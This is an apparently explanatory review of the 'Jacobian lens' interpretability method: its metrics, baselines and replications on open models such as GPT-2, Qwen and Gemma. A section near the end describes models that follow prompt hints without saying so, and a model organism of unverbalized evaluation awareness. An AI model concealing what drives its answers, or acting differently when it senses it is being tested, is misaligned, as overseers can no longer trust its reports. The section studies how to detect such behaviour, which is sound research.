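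The AUC has the same problem. In the 25-layer example, random orderings would score about 0.06 with $K$ = 1,000, so scores near that level need a baseline before anyone compares them. *The Jacobian lens*, an interactive tutorial, applies the six prompt sets of Gurnee and colleagues to a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters. The Jacobian lens scored much higher than the logit lens on the typo set (0.781 against 0.432) but only slightly higher on the poetry set (0.039 against 0.031). The tutorial counts both as wins for the Jacobian lens, though it notes that neither lens reads much on poetry. The exact chance level for that model depends on its vocabulary and on $K$, but a lead of 0.008 is weak evidence that either lens detected the planned rhymes.

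### The original comparison of three lenses

The six prompt sets cover two-step factual questions (multihop), association, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. Every intermediate concept is a single-token word. Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on all four measurements:

| Measurement | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
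|---|---|---|---|
| Concept recovery (AUC of pass@k) | Best on all six sets | Second | Worst |
| Ablation effect on multihop prompts | About twice that of the others | Smaller | Smaller |
| Swap success on three Claude models | Highest on each | Lower | Lower |
| Next-token agreement | Worst through most of the network | In between | Best at every layer |

The Jacobian lens recovered concepts modestly better than the logit lens on the multihop and association sets and substantially better on the other four. The any-layer rule may understate the difference. Between layers 38 and 58 (on the paper's scale of 0 to 100), the Jacobian lens began to recover intermediates, but the logit lens mostly did not. The logit lens still received full credit if it recovered the same word at layer 70. Researchers interested in when a concept appears should also report pass@k for each layer.

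The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. At the positions tested, the next token was a full stop in one set and a line break in the other, so there was little reason to expect a lens trained to predict the next token to show the concept.

Most of these results appear only as plots, so they are hard to reproduce exactly. The paper also describes the ablation in two ways. According to the text, the researchers removed the direction at the position where they read the lens, but according to a figure caption, they removed it at all positions (except the target position in poetry). The second version could have a much larger effect, so a replication should try both.

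Some of the twofold difference in the ablation results could also come from how much each ablation changes the activation. For example, if an activation has a component of 5 along one lens's vector and 1 along another's, ablating the first changes the activation more. Removing an equal amount along a random direction would show how much of the effect depends on the direction itself.

The swap results are harder to explain away. On 50 two-step questions, with targets chosen at random from the same category, Jacobian lens swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval around 70% is about 56% to 81%, so a replication that obtained 60% would not contradict the Sonnet and Opus results.

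A swap could still succeed for the wrong reason if the vector for "spider" partly overlapped with the one for "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which suggests they acted before the model had computed the answer.

They also built vectors for the intermediates without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same concept. They split each vector into a part made of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. Swapping the first part produced the predicted answer on 61% of 90 prompts, although it held only about 10–15% of the vector's variance. Swapping the remainder succeeded on 28%, and this fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values. The swaps can therefore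 succeed even when the concept's vector was not taken from the lens.

A failed swap is harder to interpret. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged countries, months, animals or number words in prompts that asked for different facts about them. Only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Failures were concentrated where the activation had little similarity to the source concept's vector before the swap, as with number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them.

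Readouts and swaps can also disagree. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens readout at similar rates whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or detect a switch of language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks on nearly every trial but had little effect on the other two. This experiment used only eight passages, but it shows that a high pass@k is not evidence that the model uses what the lens reads out. A low pass@k also does not show that the model lacks the information, because the model wrapped lines at the right width even though line lengths were almost absent from the readout.

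### Is poor next-token agreement a feature?

Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens's poor next-token agreement "a feature rather than a defect". There are good reasons for the two rankings to differ: training gives the tuned lens an advantage in predicting the output, and Ostrow and colleagues' theory predicts that the Jacobian lens will miss information that changes from word to word. For example, losing the type of the next word would make next-token prediction worse but might matter little for finding "Mars".

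The measurements also reward different orderings of the same words. Suppose a model's final probabilities for "red", "Mars" and "the" are 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09:

| Lens output for "red", "Mars", "the" | KL divergence from the model | "Mars" in the top 1 | "Mars" in the top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.13 | No | Yes |
| 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 1.62 | Yes | Yes |

The second lens agrees much less with the model but scores higher at pass@1, and the two lenses tie at pass@2. A lens can therefore do well on both measurements if $k$ is large enough for the top $k$ predictions to include both the answer and the intermediate concept.

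So low agreement with the output isn't necessary for finding intermediates. It isn't a sign of quality either, since a lens with a random matrix would also agree poorly with the output. Three lenses are also too few to establish a general trade-off, because two unrelated rankings of three lenses would be exact opposites one time in six. The better argument for the Jacobian lens is that its directions also did best in the ablation and swap tests.

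Yan and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they also measured next-token prediction with their filtered versions of the Jacobian lens. They counted how many consecutive layers, ending at the last, ranked the actual next token first. The table sets this beside their concept score, which counts repeated appearances and so differs from pass@k. Both are averages over six tasks:

| Position pairs used to fit the lens | Layers predicting the next token | Concept score |
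|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

Removing the effect on the current position lowered both the concept score and the next-token measure, and keeping the largest 20% of pairs raised both. If next-token information got in the way of finding concepts, the removal should have raised the concept score. Yan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are positively related. The multihop task is a partial exception, because using only later positions reduced the next-token measure from 1.65 to 1.15 layers but left the concept score almost unchanged (16.6 against 16.8). The next-token measure is coarse, since most versions of the lens averaged about one layer on it.

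Next-token agreement is therefore the wrong test for a claim about intermediate concepts, as the "feature" view holds. A test on GPT-2 in which the Jacobian lens predicted next tokens worse than the logit lens does not refute that claim. But Yan and colleagues' results do not suggest that a lens must predict the output badly to find intermediate concepts well. Next-token agreement remains useful for checking code. In the last few layers, all three lenses converged on the model's prediction, so a Jacobian lens whose predictions differ strongly from the model's there probably contains an error.

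### Good ranks without any content

The random orderings in the chance calculation treat all tokens alike, but real lenses do not. GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds a learned shift $\beta$ after scaling the normalised vector $\hat{h}$ by $g$, so the logits are

$$W_U(g \odot \hat{h}) + W_U\beta$$

The second term gives each token a fixed score that does not depend on the activation. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a correlation of 0.656 between this term and the logarithm of token frequency. At layer 0, subtracting the term worsened the rank of the model's own top token from 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the Jacobian lens (ranks start at 0). Much of the apparent agreement with the model had therefore come from a fixed preference for common tokens.

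RMSNorm has no such shift, but if all activations at a layer share a large component, that component also gives each token a nearly constant score.

A fixed list of tokens, sorted from most to least frequent, can get good next-token ranks because the next token is often a comma or "the". Intermediate concepts are usually rarer words, but the list can still recover some of them at large $k$. If "big" is the 400th most frequent token and "Mars" the 9,000th, the list recovers "big" on every prompt at $k$ = 1,000, but neither word at $k$ = 10. Pass@10 is therefore less affected by token frequency than an AUC that extends to large $k$.

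The simplest remedy is to score such a list as if it were a lens. This frequency-only baseline uses the same token order for every prompt and layer, so its pass@k measures how many concepts a lens could recover without using the model's activations. As with the tuned lens, a readout of each layer's average activation is a stronger baseline, because it includes the lens's own bias toward certain tokens. The three-lens comparison had no frequency-only baseline. Frequency probably doesn't explain why the Jacobian lens came first, because the tuned lens, which is biased toward common words in early layers, came last, but it could still inflate all three scores.

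Matched distractors control for the properties of individual words. For each concept, the researcher picks words of the same category with similar frequency and unembedding length, such as "ant" and "bee" for "spider", and compares their best ranks with the concept's on the same prompt. With nine equally likely distractors, the concept would rank first 10% of the time by chance. The researcher can also shuffle the concepts among prompts of the same set and recompute pass@k. Shuffling keeps the words and the number of layers the same, so it also corrects for the any-layer rule.

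Distractors can make the test too strict if the model is also considering them. When Claude had to count the characters in a 40-character line, the Jacobian lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41 and 43. Changing the question avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passage after each of two questions. The word "adjective" or its abbreviation appeared at three positions when the question asked for the next word's part of speech, and at none when it asked for the next word itself. The target word was also the same, so a fixed preference for "adjective" cannot explain the difference.

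Finally, the researcher should count the distinct top tokens and read the lists, because median rank alone can make a poor lens look like an improvement. The GPT-2 post describes a version of the Jacobian lens that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries. This version beat the logit lens on median next-token rank at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens came first across 60 prompts, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two dimensions in which GPT-2 has unusually large activations.

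### Claims, measurements and controls

| Claim | Measurement | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The readout predicts the model's output | KL divergence or top-token agreement at each layer | The model's average output as a baseline; agreement with the model at the last layer |
| The lens can decode an intermediate concept | pass@k at small $k$, or its AUC with $K$ stated | Frequency-only list; shuffled concepts; matched distractors; count of distinct top tokens; reading the lists |
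| The lens decodes the concept earlier than another lens does | pass@k at each layer | The same prompts, positions and layers for both lenses |
| The output depends on the direction | KL divergence after ablation | Removing an equal amount along a random direction and along a distractor's vector |
| The model uses the direction as that concept | Success rate of swaps | Swapping the answers directly; swapping unrelated concepts; checking that the model knows the answer the target implies |

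## What did attempts to replicate the Jacobian lens find?

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so outside researchers cannot reproduce the published numbers and have instead tried to replicate the claims on open models. The Jacobian lens recovered intermediate concepts in models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, though not on every kind of prompt. Swapping concepts changed the answers of several models, but often less specifically than in Claude. One developer could not replicate the finding that removing the J-space damages reasoning more than routine prediction. On GPT-2, the lens predicted the next token less accurately than the logit lens did, as Anthropic had also found on Claude.

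Individuals or small teams made most of these attempts, and few report how much their results vary between fits. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Welcome to the J-Space*, announced ready-made lenses for 12 open models on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, so a replication no longer requires fitting one. A downloaded lens still has to match the model under study. Neuronpedia had fitted its Gemma lens to the base model, so *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, fitted a new lens to the chat version using 100 sequences of Wikipedia text.

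### Qwen 3.6 27B

Anthropic sent a draft of its paper to Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and published his review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). For the review, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They used 25 sequences of 128 tokens, mostly from the Pile, with the penultimate layer as the target. They left out the first four positions because of their large norms.

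| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept that the model is asked to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think of a concept during another task | Moderate success |
| Comparing representations between layers | Similar blocks of layers, but less distinct |
| Multilingual prompts | Readouts and swaps replicated |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, but the team counts it as replicated |
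| Two-step facts | Swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

This is the broadest independent test so far, and it included useful baselines. Nanda and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, and read or swapped the answer and the Chinese word for each intermediate. But they had to write new prompts suited to Qwen's abilities and did little to refine them. They say the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to their own mistakes or to a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible but untested.

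Their scores are not comparable with Anthropic's because they measured readouts by the harmonic mean of the concept's rank, which depends mostly on the best ranks. For example, the harmonic mean for four prompts with ranks of 1, 4, 30 and 2,000 is 3.1, but it rises to 10.6 without the first prompt.

The association result depends on a judgement the team made after seeing the scores. Their dataset accepted only one correct word per prompt, which made the task very hard, and relevant words ranked much higher than others in the examples they read. This is a reasonable argument, but a second dataset that accepted several words would provide better evidence.

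The two-step result matters most for the lens's central claim. On Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, but on Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda and colleagues suspect that their facts were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related vectors. If so, replacing France with China would also partly replace Paris with Beijing, and the answer could change without any intermediate step. Their experiment shows that the lens's directions affect the answer, but it doesn't show that Qwen reasons through the intermediate concept.

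A summary of *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* says that the team replicated "the core claims". That is fair for the claim that readable concepts exist and affect the output, but the full results are more mixed.

Nanda considers the lens useful for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them. He expects false positives. He also expects the lens's errors to matter more in interventions than in readouts, because adding or removing an inaccurate vector disturbs unrelated information. He doubts some of Anthropic's experiments on longer generated text. For example, removing the vector for "fake" may only stop the model from writing the word, which then changes what it writes afterwards.

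The team also found that ambiguous sentences, including puns, crossword clues and lines of verse, produced a readout that Anthropic had not reported. It contained single Chinese tokens from Qwen's vocabulary for phrases such as "what does it mean". Subtracting these tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. But subtraction can push an activation well outside its normal range, and removing the vectors' components from the activations instead had little effect. Nanda and colleagues call the result preliminary. It does show that the vocabulary limits what the lens can display, since a model without such tokens could not produce this readout.

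They also fitted a lens to a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, using only four prompts. The fitting took about an hour on eight H200 processors. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it thoroughly.

### Intermediate concepts on smaller models

The most direct replication of concept recovery comes from *The Jacobian lens*, the interactive tutorial. Its developers fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B on 100 passages of Wikipedia text, which took about 11 hours on a laptop, and used Anthropic's own six prompt sets. The AUC of pass@k was higher for the Jacobian lens on every set:

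| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-step facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

On the first four sets, the difference between the lenses is too large to dismiss as an effect of the any-layer rule, which applies equally to both. Results on the last two sets are close to chance, and the tutorial reports no frequency-only baseline for any of the six.

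The advantage came from the middle layers. At layer 17 of 24, the Jacobian lens gave 59.5% of the concepts a better rank than the logit lens did. In the early layers, it did so for only 15.8%. A replication that tested only early layers could therefore suggest that the Jacobian lens makes readouts worse. The tutorial did not include swaps or a tuned lens, so it replicates the claim about decoding but does not test the claim about use.

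*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, illustrates the effect with a single prompt, which adds little evidence. It applied both lenses to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model given the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used the lens to look for facts that a model leaves out of its answers. They studied Minerva-7B, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English, and fitted the lens on 100 sequences with Anthropic's code. (Their printed formula multiplies the matrices in an order that is not mathematically defined, so a replication should follow the code.)

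One replication used 125 prompts, combining 25 facts with five ways of stating a related falsehood. For example, one prompt asked how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has. The model answered as if the falsehood were true on 29 prompts. On those 29, the true name ("Paris" in the example) ranked in the top 10 at layers 19 to 29 of 32 on 25 prompts with the Jacobian lens and 21 with the logit lens.

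All four disagreements favoured the Jacobian lens, but four are too few to rule out chance. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way with probability $2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$, the p-value Davide and Collovà report. The difference also depends on the cutoff. On those four prompts, the true name ranked 8th or 9th under the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st under the logit lens, so both lenses would have found it with a cutoff of 25.

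The words "capital of France" could bring up "Paris" by themselves, regardless of how the model processed "London", so the readout also doesn't show that Minerva detected the false claim. Comparing these prompts with ones that mention the capital of France without a false claim would help distinguish recall from error detection.

### The failure on GPT-2

A forum post reports the clearest negative result, on the small and medium versions of GPT-2. Its author wrote a new implementation with AI help and checked it against the logit lens and finite differences, so a simple coding error is unlikely. The author fitted the first lens on 30 sequences, tested it on 60 new prompts, and measured the median rank it gave to the model's top token.

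The Jacobian lens lost at all 11 layers of the small model. In early layers, its median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43. The author then varied the set-up:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit on 150 sequences | Still behind at all 11 layers |
| Subtract the fixed preference for common tokens | Still behind at all 11 layers |
| Keep only the largest 1% of matrix entries | Ahead at 7 of 11 layers, but with filler tokens |
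| Leave out the first 16 or 32 positions | Much better, but still behind at all 11 layers |
| Use GPT-2 medium | Ahead at 1 of 23 layers, according to the post |

The single win on GPT-2 medium is doubtful. The post gives a median rank of 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens. Lower ranks are better, so the Jacobian lens narrowly lost, unless the two figures were swapped by mistake.

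These tests make it unlikely that a small fitting corpus or the preference for common tokens explains the loss. The effect of skipping positions is less settled. In early layers, the average median rank improved from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32. The rank was still improving when the test stopped, but the Jacobian lens remained far behind the logit lens. Skipping positions made no meaningful difference on Claude, so a choice that hardly affects one model can change another's results about twentyfold. Correct derivatives also don't guarantee a useful lens, because an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in the average, as Ostrow and colleagues point out.

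The post concludes that the Jacobian lens "does not work" on these models, but its evidence supports only the claim that the lens is worse at predicting GPT-2's next token. The post never tests how well the lens recovers intermediate concepts, which is where it did best on Claude despite being similarly worse at next-token prediction. As the post acknowledges, the logit lens already works well on GPT-2, so a correction for changing coordinates has less to improve.

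The post's second measurement is closer to the lens's purpose. At layer 9 of the small model, the author compared how much probability the Jacobian lens and the logit lens gave to the actual tokens at the next five positions. The Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats (units of natural logarithm) at every position, so it typically gave the actual token less than a thousandth of the probability that the logit lens gave it.

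This is a real failure to predict upcoming text, but log-probability heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The Jacobian lens is not trained to output accurate probabilities, so comparing ranks would be fairer.

The gap was smaller on GPT-2 medium than on the small model at all five positions, although the post claims that it widened with model size. The medium model's gaps were 4.97, 6.75, 7.24, 7.18 and 7.28 nats, so within that model the gap widened with distance up to the third position and then levelled off. The post also does not say which layer of the medium model it used. Layer 9 is three-quarters of the way through the small model but less than halfway through the medium one, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable.

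### Swaps and selectivity on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2

*JLence* covers more of the causal claims. Its developer rebuilt the method from a blog post by Nikolenko, who had tested it on small Qwen models. The developer then ran it on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion. The developer judges success partly by how closely the results match those in the blog post, so *JLence* is only an indirect test of Anthropic's paper.

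According to the repository, five of six findings replicated. One of the five is that the code passed its checks. Another is a set of one-word answers about the model's wishes and fears, labeled anecdotal there. The other three concern a two-step question, a swap, and the agreement between each lens and the model's own prediction.

The two-step question was to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. On all four models, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" highly at a much earlier layer than the logit lens did. On Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25 of 42, with "France" just behind, while the logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31. But the Eiffel Tower is strongly associated with Paris, so the model could reach the answer without first identifying the country. A landmark outside the capital would make a better test.

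For the swap, the developer replaced France with China in the middle layers and asked for the capital, language, continent and currency. As a control, the developer ran the same swap on questions about Germany, whose answers should not change.

| Model | Continent of France after the swap | Capital of Germany after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Asia (probability 0.70) | Berlin falls from 0.48 to 0.008 |
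| Qwen2.5-7B | Asia (0.90) | Beijing stays at about 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B (chat version) | Asia (0.96) | Beijing rises to 0.72 |

The swap changed the answers about France on all three models, but it left the answers about Germany unchanged only on Qwen2.5-7B. A likely reason is that activations for Germany also have a component along the vector for France, which the swap turns into a component along the vector for China. On the other two models, the experiment shows that the vector for France affects answers about countries, but not that it represents France. This weakens the result on Gemma-2-9B, which the repository describes as its strongest.

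The sixth finding, selectivity, did not replicate. In Claude, heavy removal of the J-space ruined multi-step reasoning but left many routine predictions intact. On the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the developer removed 40 directions at layers 15 to 32 and compared the damage with that from removing a random subspace of the same size:

| Directions removed | Loss on multi-step reasoning | Loss on automatic abilities |
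|---|---|---|
| J-space | 35.6% | 17.4% |
| Random | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The repository concludes that the J-space is not selective, because removing it harmed reasoning about as much as removing random directions did. But the table can also be read as supporting Anthropic's claim, since removing the J-space hurt reasoning twice as much as automatic abilities, while removing random directions hurt automatic abilities more than reasoning. The table covers only one model and one random subspace, with no measure of uncertainty, so it is not enough to tell which reading is right.

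The size of the random effect is puzzling, because forty directions are only about 1.1% of the model's 3,584 dimensions. A few very large entries in the activations could explain it. If one entry is 1,000 and all the others together have a length of 50, removing 40 random directions changes the vector by about 106, mostly in the other entries. The control would then add noise about twice as large as those entries. Random directions that avoid the large entries would make a better comparison.

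The ablation also differs from Anthropic's. For this test, the developer used singular value decomposition to find directions that many J-lens vectors share, and removed the same 40 directions from every input. Gurnee and colleagues instead use gradient pursuit to choose vectors for each activation.

In another test, on the Qwen models, the developer did choose vectors for each input, but took the highest-scoring ones all at once. This can select near-duplicates. Suppose three J-lens vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the activation is (3, 0, 2). Their scores are 3, 2.4 and 2, so the top two are the first and second, and removing them leaves (0, 0, 2). Gradient pursuit also takes the first vector, but then rescores the vectors against what remains and takes the third, so removing its choices leaves nothing. In a real vocabulary, the top 12 vectors might all correspond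 to variants of one word, so removing them would leave the other concepts in place. Removing the chosen vectors did not make reasoning collapse in this test either, and removing random directions did at least as much damage.

The quality of the lens may matter even more. To save memory, the repository's command for the Gemma ablation fits the lens on eight 16-token fragments, or 128 tokens in total, whereas Anthropic used 128,000. The failed test therefore differed from Anthropic's in the model, the ablation and the amount of fitting text, and any of these could explain the failure.

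The failure of a language swap is harder to attribute to the choice of ablation. In the Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-9B, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language the model named, as in Claude, but unlike in Claude, it also made the continuation French. One explanation offered in the repository is that only much larger models keep these two uses of the information separate, but nobody has tested this across sizes within one model family.

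### Does a swap need the Jacobian?

The experiment on Minerva suggests that logit-lens vectors are also useful for interventions, at least in later layers, although Barez and colleagues say that they largely lack this use. Davide and Collovà took the 25 prompts on which the Jacobian lens had found the true name and removed the vector for the false one, such as "London". The true name returned in 13 answers with the J-lens vector and in 12 with the logit lens's plain unembedding vector. They intervened between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, where the two lenses give similar directions, so the Jacobian could still help in earlier layers.

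The intervention had a specific effect. Two annotators who did not know which vector had been removed judged that 11 answers had become correct, compared with none after the removal of a random direction. It is less clear how the intervention worked, because it removed "London" at every position, including in the question, and the model may simply have read a question about the capital of France. Masking the false name in the prompt would show whether this alone restores the right answer.

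### Detecting hidden behaviour

Several researchers have tested whether the lens can detect something that a model does not say. One commenter on Nanda's review preregistered such a test, using Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B and a model that sometimes followed hints in its prompts without mentioning them. On new data, the lens scored 0.746 at detecting these unmentioned hints, and a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only the text, scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance, so the lens has not been shown to detect more than can be detected from the text alone.

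The commenter also ran a control on the same questions without hints, so there was no hidden hint use to detect. Each question kept the label of its hinted version. The lens scored 0.591, which the commenter called chance. If the scores are AUROCs, however, chance is 0.5, which is outside the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The lens may have picked up on the difficulty of the questions, which would predict the labels if the model follows hints more often on difficult questions.

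"Chance" could also mean the score available from the questions alone. In that case 0.591 is a sensible baseline, but measuring the lens's result against it reduces the lens's advantage from 0.246 to 0.155. The control does not support the comment's claim that there were no false signals. The commenter also reports that the signal remained after the model's written reasoning was removed, with a score of 0.620, compared with 0.59 when random passages of the same length were removed. That difference of 0.03 is small relative to the width of the interval above.

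The choice of words to look for can matter as much as the lens. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used Jacobian lens readouts to predict whether a specially prepared model would produce a certain marker in its response. The table gives the AUROCs just before the response began, for a readout taken from Anthropic's work and for one based on a longer word list:

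| Test set | Anthropic's readout | Longer word list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

A researcher who used only the first readout might have concluded that the lens detects almost nothing, but the second showed a clear signal on three of the four sets. A researcher could also overestimate what the lens detects by trying many word lists and reporting the best score.

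Another collection, *jspace-lenses*, includes a classifier that predicts wrong answers to trivia questions from lens readouts. Its developer trained it on one Gemma 4 model and reports AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.78 on others. The developer also recorded how confident each model was in its output, but the summary does not include a score for predicting wrong answers from confidence alone, so it is unclear whether the lens adds anything to that much simpler predictor.

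### Does the gain depend on size or architecture?

One claim in online discussion is that the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens on some architectures and does nothing on others, regardless of size. The claim circulates as a quotation without models or figures. One reply offers a plausible explanation: if a model keeps the same coordinates through all its layers, there is nothing for the Jacobian to correct. The published comparisons do not yet allow a test of either idea:

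| Model | Parameters | Better at the model's own next token | Better at intermediate concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Logit lens at every layer | Not tested |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Logit lens at nearly every layer | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8 billion | Not reported | Jacobian lens on all six sets |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | Logit lens level or ahead in the middle layers | Jacobian lens, on one prompt |
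| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | Jacobian lens in the middle layers | Jacobian lens, on one prompt |
| Minerva | 7 billion | Not tested | Jacobian lens, but not significantly |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | Jacobian lens in the middle layers, logit lens later | Jacobian lens, on one prompt |

At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens agreed with the model's top next token 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens. Model size could explain this difference, but so could the larger model's separate unembedding. The Claude results also don't fit an effect of size, because Claude is presumably much larger than these models and the Jacobian lens was the worst of three readouts through most of its network.

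Model size seems to affect how much the ordinary Jacobian lens misses. *R-lens* reports that the modified R-lens's advantage over it grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. That comparison leaves out the logit lens, so it does not address the original claim.

Two experiments would help distinguish between the explanations. The Pythia models share a design and training data across sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so fitting a lens to each would measure the effect of size. Comparing GPT-2 small with the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo would hold size nearly constant while changing how well the logit lens works. If the Jacobian lens helps by correcting coordinates, it should improve on the logit lens much more in GPT-Neo than in GPT-2 small.

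### Results by claim

| Claim | Held | Failed or mixed | Not tested in these replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jacobian lens recovers intermediate concepts better than the logit lens | Qwen3.5-0.8B on four sets; typos and multilingual prompts on Qwen 3.6 27B | Poetry and arithmetic on Qwen 3.6 27B; Minerva not significant | GPT-2 |
| It recovers them better than the tuned lens | | | All models |
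| It predicts the next token worse than the logit lens | GPT-2 | Reversed in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B | Minerva |
| Swapping a concept changes the answer | Qwen2.5, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen 3.6 27B | Also changed answers about Germany on two of three models | GPT-2 and Qwen3.5-0.8B |
| Swaps of the intermediate act before swaps of the answer | | Swapping the answer worked better on Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 |
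| Removing the J-space harms reasoning selectively | | Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2-9B, with a different ablation | Anthropic's ablation on any open model |
| The lens detects hidden behaviour better than the text alone does | | Qwen2.5-7B, below the preregistered margin | Comparison with output confidence on Gemma 4 |

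## When does a null result count as a failed replication?

In a null result, the published effect does not appear, either because it is absent or because the test could not have shown it. For example, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* tested only how well the lens predicts tokens, so its result could not refute the claim about intermediate concepts.

### What to exclude first

A null result casts doubt on the original claim only after six ordinary explanations have been ruled out. The table lists them roughly by how much work they take to check. The last is easy to diagnose but often takes a lot of work to fix, because someone has to write and verify more prompts.

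| Explanation | Test that excludes it |
|---|---|
| A bug | Positive controls for each part of the code and for the whole pipeline |
| Too little fitting data | Refitting on more text; comparing lenses fitted on separate halves |
| The model cannot do the task | Asking the model, and keeping only prompts it answers correctly |
| A different metric | Computing the original metric on the same readouts |
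| A different scale or architecture | Running the same code on the original model, or on one where others found the effect |
| Too few test items | Comparing the confidence interval with the published rate |

A positive control is a test with a known answer that a working implementation must pass. Comparing the last layer with the model's own logits, replacing the Jacobian with the identity and checking finite differences are all positive controls for the lens, but they don't test the code that scores its output. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "spider" with and without a leading space, and *The Jacobian lens* tracks only the one with the space. A script that looks up the other token could report that a lens never finds the concept even if the concept ranks first every time. To catch this error, a researcher can score prompts on which the model is about to output the concept itself,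 because the word must then rank first by the last layer.

Another control is to add a word's J-lens vector $v_w$ to an activation and check whether the word's score rises. This tests the scoring code but not the lens, because adding $a\,v_w$ with $a > 0$ raises the score before normalisation by $a\|v_w\|^2$ even if the matrix used to compute $v_w$ is wrong.

The most informative control is to run the whole pipeline on a model and prompts that have already produced a published success. For the Jacobian lens, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Anthropic's six prompt sets would work. If the pipeline recovers concepts there but not on a new model, the code is probably sound.

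Repeating the same run does not rule out a difference in procedure. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tested an automated system that re-runs interpretability studies. In one case, the system recovered a circuit (a set of model components that perform a task) that overlapped with the original but scored 0.72 instead of 0.66. The gap appeared in all three runs, which suggests a difference in procedure rather than random variation.

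A common way to check whether a lens was fitted on enough data is to watch the average Jacobian settle as prompts are added. For its DeepSeek lens, *jspace-lenses* reports a final relative change of about 0.05 after 40 prompts. Such a change can understate the error in the average. If single prompts vary by $\sigma$, the $n$th prompt moves the average by about $\sigma/n$, but the average still has an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times larger. If 0.05 is the change from the last prompt alone, the error is about 0.05 × √40, or 32% of the matrix's size. Comparing lenses fitted on two halves of the corpus measures the error directly. *JLence* reports that small corpora left the early layers noisy and that a larger Wikipedia corpus visibly improved them, so a null result confined to early layers is weak evidence if the lens was fitted on a small corpus.

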